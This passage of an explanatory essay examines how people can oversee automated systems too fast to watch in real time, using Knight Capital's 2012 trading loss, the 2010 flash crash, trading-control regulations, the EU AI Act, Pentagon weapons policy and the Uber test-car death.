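Commanders have serious reasons to strike quickly. US planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a slower attack might have led to American deaths. Some targets also move, so a mobile missile launcher may be visible for only ten minutes and a militant may be at a known address for only one night. But a quick strike doesn't always require a quick decision. Analysts can establish whether a man is a militant days before anybody knows where he will be sleeping, and can check a list of buildings before the order to attack. On the day, they would then have to check only what might have changed, such as whether a family had arrived.

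The launcher that nobody had seen before is the hard case because analysts must identify it and decide whether to act within the same few minutes. This case is closest to missile defence, and the argument for letting a machine act is strongest here, though still weaker than for a Patriot battery. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts the constrained setting of air defence with ground operations and cities, where trained AI systems may meet conditions unlike anything in their training data. The harm from waiting is also less certain. If a Patriot battery holds fire, the people it protects may die within a minute, but if an analyst lets a launcher go, it may fire later or somebody may find it again.

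## How can people oversee a system that is too fast to watch?

People have to keep pace with a system only when they oversee it as it runs. If it is too fast for them, they can still decide beforehand what it may do and examine afterwards what it did. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes oversight when people design a system, while it runs, and when they inspect it later.

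### Moving the decision to a slower moment

The firm with the ransomware tool could test it before use, but it would need many trials to show that mistakes are rare. If the tool makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the firm can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a mistake, on cases like the real ones. Tests also cover only the conditions that the testers thought of. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against assuming that a system will meet only those conditions, or that it will hand over to a person when it meets different ones.

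A limit on what the tool may do protects the firm even when nobody foresaw the problem:

worst needless harm = actions allowed before someone answers × harm per action.

Suppose the firm has 1,000 computers and lets the tool disconnect 20 in an hour. After the twentieth, the tool stops and calls the analyst. If a software update makes every computer rewrite its files, the firm loses the use of 20 computers instead of 1,000, and she has time to work out what happened. But in a real outbreak on 60 computers, 40 stay online until she answers. In effect, the firm returns to approval mode only in the rare hours when the tool reaches the limit.

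The firm can also restrict the tool to actions the analyst can undo, such as isolating a computer, and release new versions in stages. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers because the company sent it to everyone at once. If 1 per cent of them had received it first, about 85,000 would have crashed before anybody could stop it. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages.

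Later review can't help the case being reviewed, but it can improve the tool for future cases. If 2 per cent of disconnections are needless, an analyst who examines 100 at random has a 13 per cent chance of finding none of them. If she examines 300, the chance is 0.2 per cent. To learn what the tool misses, she also has to sample cases in which it did nothing.

Review after the event can be hurried too. In the workshops run by Faas and colleagues, four groups of three had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were held to design better screens, so they don't show how many errors people caught.

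Stock markets use all of these measures, partly because of two failures in which programs traded faster than anyone could follow.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, later brought a case against the firm and traced the cause back nine years (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

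In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers that sent orders to the market. The function broke a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled. This did no harm as long as Power Peg stayed off.

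In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange by writing code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check. Knight installed the code in stages, starting on 27 July, but the exchange's programme began only on 1 August, so the early stages probably included no real orders that could have exposed the mistake.

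At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already filled. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account at the open, but that account held positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell which one was responsible. Their monitoring screen had no automatic alerts, didn't show each account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

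The technology team tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which activated Power Peg on those too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, at about 10:15, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

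That is about 1,500 trades a second and a loss of $10 million a minute. The account had a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

Sterz and colleagues, whom Faas and colleagues cite, argue that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to use it, control over their own actions and the right intentions. Knight's staff could have disconnected the system, but they didn't know what was wrong and had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. A rule to disconnect the system before looking for the fault would have helped them more than a better diagnosis.

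Knight also could not undo most of the damage, because the exchanges cancelled its trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, programs that mostly worked as designed caused a much larger disturbance. It began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes most of this timeline from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator. The 2:51 entry and the 14-second burst of trading come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

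| Time (p.m., New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast automated traders trade about 27,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders fall below 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
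| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling, after continuing as the price rose |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to where it started |

The fund had set its program to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. CNNMoney (2010) reported that other traders resold what they bought, which raised the volume and led the program to sell more. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, its sales would keep growing. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points.

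The fund's staff had 13 minutes before the pause, far longer than a driver or a missile crew gets. They could also have set a minimum price before the sale began, so that no one had to react during it. The joint report, in a passage quoted by the SEC Historical Society, similarly warned that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores prices.

Trouble in individual shares continued after the five-second pause. Many firms' trading systems had stopped when they detected the sudden fall, which was a sensible precaution for each firm but removed buyers from the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was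 "no one culprit".

### What each market control stops and misses

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors or duplicates. This check happens before the order reaches the market, so nobody has to react. If Knight had capped its unwanted positions at $100 million and linked the cap to its orders, trading would have stopped after about 40 seconds at the average rate those positions grew.

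Knight was already subject to the rule and had some controls. One stopped orders priced more than 9.5 per cent from the market, but it didn't cover the 212 customer orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had covered them, it would not have stopped a large number of orders at ordinary prices.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires trading firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their orders that haven't yet resulted in trades. ESMA, the EU markets regulator, says a single decision by the firm should be enough to cancel them. Somebody still has to make that decision, and cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. At Knight, most of the harm came from completed trades, and the firm would also have had to disconnect the router that kept sending new orders.

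RTS 6 also requires measures that work before and after trading, including controlled deployment, stress tests and a yearly self-assessment. Under controlled deployment, a firm sets limits on a new program's orders and positions before using it. Firms must limit how often a strategy can repeat itself, and a program that reaches the limit stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If a problem gets past these checks, a real-time alert must arrive within five seconds. At Knight's rate, five seconds meant about 7,400 trades and a loss of $850,000, which the firm could have survived if someone had acted on the alert.

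*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have mechanisms, such as trading halts, for managing sharp price movements.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the price or size of an order | A typing mistake, or an order far from the market price | Many small orders at normal prices |
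| Capital limit for the whole firm | A runaway program like Knight's | Losses below the limit, and a large sale the firm intended |
| Limit on repetition | A program stuck in a loop | A harmful strategy that runs only a few times |
| Kill function | Orders still waiting in the market | Completed trades, and the harm done before someone uses it |
| Trading halt | A rapid fall in one market | Falls in connected markets that stay open |

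None of the first three would necessarily have prevented the flash crash, because the fund meant to sell 75,000 contracts and could afford to. Since a firm can only limit its own behaviour, somebody who can see the whole market has to limit what firms do to one another.

### Do trading halts help?

The E-mini's recovery is the best-known evidence for halts. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and the market reopened with an auction. Most people can't reconsider anything that quickly, so the new buy orders probably came largely from programs. The price stopped falling even though the original program was still selling. But this was one event, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause.

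*Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), an older study by Lee, Ready and Seguin, found the opposite effect. It compared shares after a halt with shares whose prices had changed by a similar amount without one. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230 per cent higher than in the comparison cases, and volatility was 50 to 115 per cent higher. However, officials often called these halts because of important news, which may have been more dramatic than the news in the comparison cases.

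Halts can also make people hurry. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, the market reached the first limit within a quarter of an hour. When it reopened, traders rushed to sell because they feared they would soon be unable to, and the market reached the second limit in a minute or two. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, three days after it had first applied.

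After the flash crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to pause trading in any single share whose price moved too far. On 24 August 2015, the system that grew out of this work paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some of the funds held shares that weren't trading either, which made the funds harder to value.

Halts of the whole US market have a more encouraging record. They stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. The S&P 500 still finished 12 per cent lower on one of those days, but halts aren't meant to keep prices from falling when investors have good reason to sell. The working group was judging a system its members ran, and it had no similar crisis without halts to compare with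 this one.

Trading halts probably help most when prices are falling because of a temporary lack of buyers, and when connected markets pause together. They are more likely to do harm when traders can predict a halt and have time to sell before it starts.

### Why identical systems can fail together

An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes come one at a time or all at once. Suppose 100 firms each have a tool that needlessly shuts down the network on one day in 100. If the tools fail independently, about one firm is down on an average day, and the chance that ten or more go down on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the firms all use the same tool and the same event triggers the fault, all 100 go down together on one day in 100 and none go down on the other 99. The earlier formulas give the same expected loss per firm in both cases, but in the second there may be too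 few repair staff, and customers can't turn to another firm.

A more accurate tool can still produce worse results overall if everyone adopts it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a mathematical model of employers choosing among job applicants. Employers who all use the same ranking share its mistakes, whereas if they judge separately, one can pick a good applicant whom another has wrongly passed over.

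Buying different software reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same cases far more often than independent errors would explain, because some cases were hard for everyone.

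The flash crash shows that systems can also fail together without any of them breaking down. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. Even combined with the slower traders who also bought and sold throughout the day, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Each trader was reasonably avoiding a large risk, so together they couldn't absorb the sale, and a test of any one program would have found nothing wrong.

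Human decisions tend to vary more. A hundred analysts in a hundred firms would look at different evidence and answer at different times, so some would probably realise that a software update was rewriting the files. But this variety gives no protection when people make the same mistakes because they share a source of information or a fear. American share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987, when people still placed most orders, although computerised selling strategies contributed. The Patriot crews had all learned from the same drills.

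### Can anyone follow the rules in a few seconds?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

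These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

An overseer can learn even a very fast system's limits in advance. She can also learn about automation bias, though Skitka's reminders to verify instructions made no difference to people's errors. She can reverse an output only if the action can be undone or the system waits for her. A stop button that nobody could press in time arguably satisfies the article's wording, but it is hard to call that effective oversight. The article requires measures suited to the system's risks and autonomy, which allows automatic halts but does not clearly require them.

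The Act does require approval for one use. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's pairs, who worked together, did no better than individuals. Two people can hardly do this within seconds, so the rule effectively prohibits acting that fast.

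Most of the fast systems in the earlier examples fall outside Article 14. The Act excludes military systems, leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle rules, and doesn't list trading programs as high-risk. It does cover AI that protects the electricity supply, where equipment may have to disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, so a person doesn't have to approve each target. The directive also requires that weapons be tested realistically and that they keep their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

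It has different rules for decisions made in seconds. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment, not people, as targets. This rule is realistic for incoming missiles, but it doesn't protect the crew of an aircraft that the system mistakes for a missile, as happened to the Tornado.

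Liu and Xu report that the US government has criticised the rival phrase "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous, and they agree that it has no universally accepted definition. "Appropriate" judgement isn't much clearer. RTS 6 sets a less ambitious standard than either phrase, but an inspector can test whether an alert arrives within five seconds.

### Green, Elish and the person at the button

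Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

TechDispatch describes a Polish system that fits Green's argument. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Green's first objection is even stronger when people must decide within seconds, which these advisers didn't have to do.

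Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan. A firm could gather such evidence for an approval button by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers stop in the time they have. TechDispatch suggests that organisations should treat a system as automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

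This standard could also delay useful tools. Green writes about government decisions, for which an agency can usually fall back on officials working without the algorithm. With a missile or a cardiac arrest, a person working without the tool may also be too slow, so refusing the tool until someone has proved that the oversight works could lead to deaths. In these cases, it makes more sense to demand evidence about the tool, its limits and its halts, and not to pretend that a person is checking each decision.

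Madeleine Elish objects that the overseer takes the blame when the system fails, and she calls this a "moral crumple zone". In a passage of *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that TechDispatch quotes, she adds that this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that came with the car. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver deserved some of the blame because she failed at her job, but Uber had assigned her alone to watch an automated car for hours, which people are known to do badly.

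The SEC held Knight responsible for having no second check, and didn't single out the technician who missed a server. Its rule also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the loss. He believed the controls complied, and didn't notice that the certificate left this out. Holding senior managers responsible is fairer, but it makes a system safer only if they find out whether the controls work.

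### Why keep a reviewer at all?

An automatic halt responds only to what its designers chose to measure. At Knight, no alarm went off, but senior staff saw that the positions were strange as soon as the market opened. If they had disconnected the system after two minutes, the loss would have been about $20 million at the average rate. They were too slow to stop the first hundred thousand bad trades, but they could have prevented more than nine tenths of the harm. People can likewise prevent most of the harm from any failure whose damage builds up over minutes.

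After a halt, somebody also has to decide when to restart the system. If it restarts by itself while the fault remains, the halt only spreads the damage over a longer period. The person deciding has more time than she had before the halt and can ask the people who know the system.

People harmed by an automated decision also need someone to review it. In many cases, EU data protection law gives them the right to have a person review a significant decision that a machine made alone. That review can take days. It would help a worker whose account a security tool had locked for no reason, but it could not undo a death caused by a weapon.

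Even if reviewers often fail, as Green's evidence suggests, a company that removes them won't necessarily replace them with something better. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It corrected the system involved but, according to the SEC, didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. A firm that responds this narrowly to a loss may well remove reviewers to save their salaries without adding limits or halts.

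To keep human reviewers without relying on them too early, a firm could borrow from the thirty-minute rule for nuclear plants. It would set its tool's limits as if nobody were watching, and loosen them only as far as trials show that its reviewers answer correctly in time.
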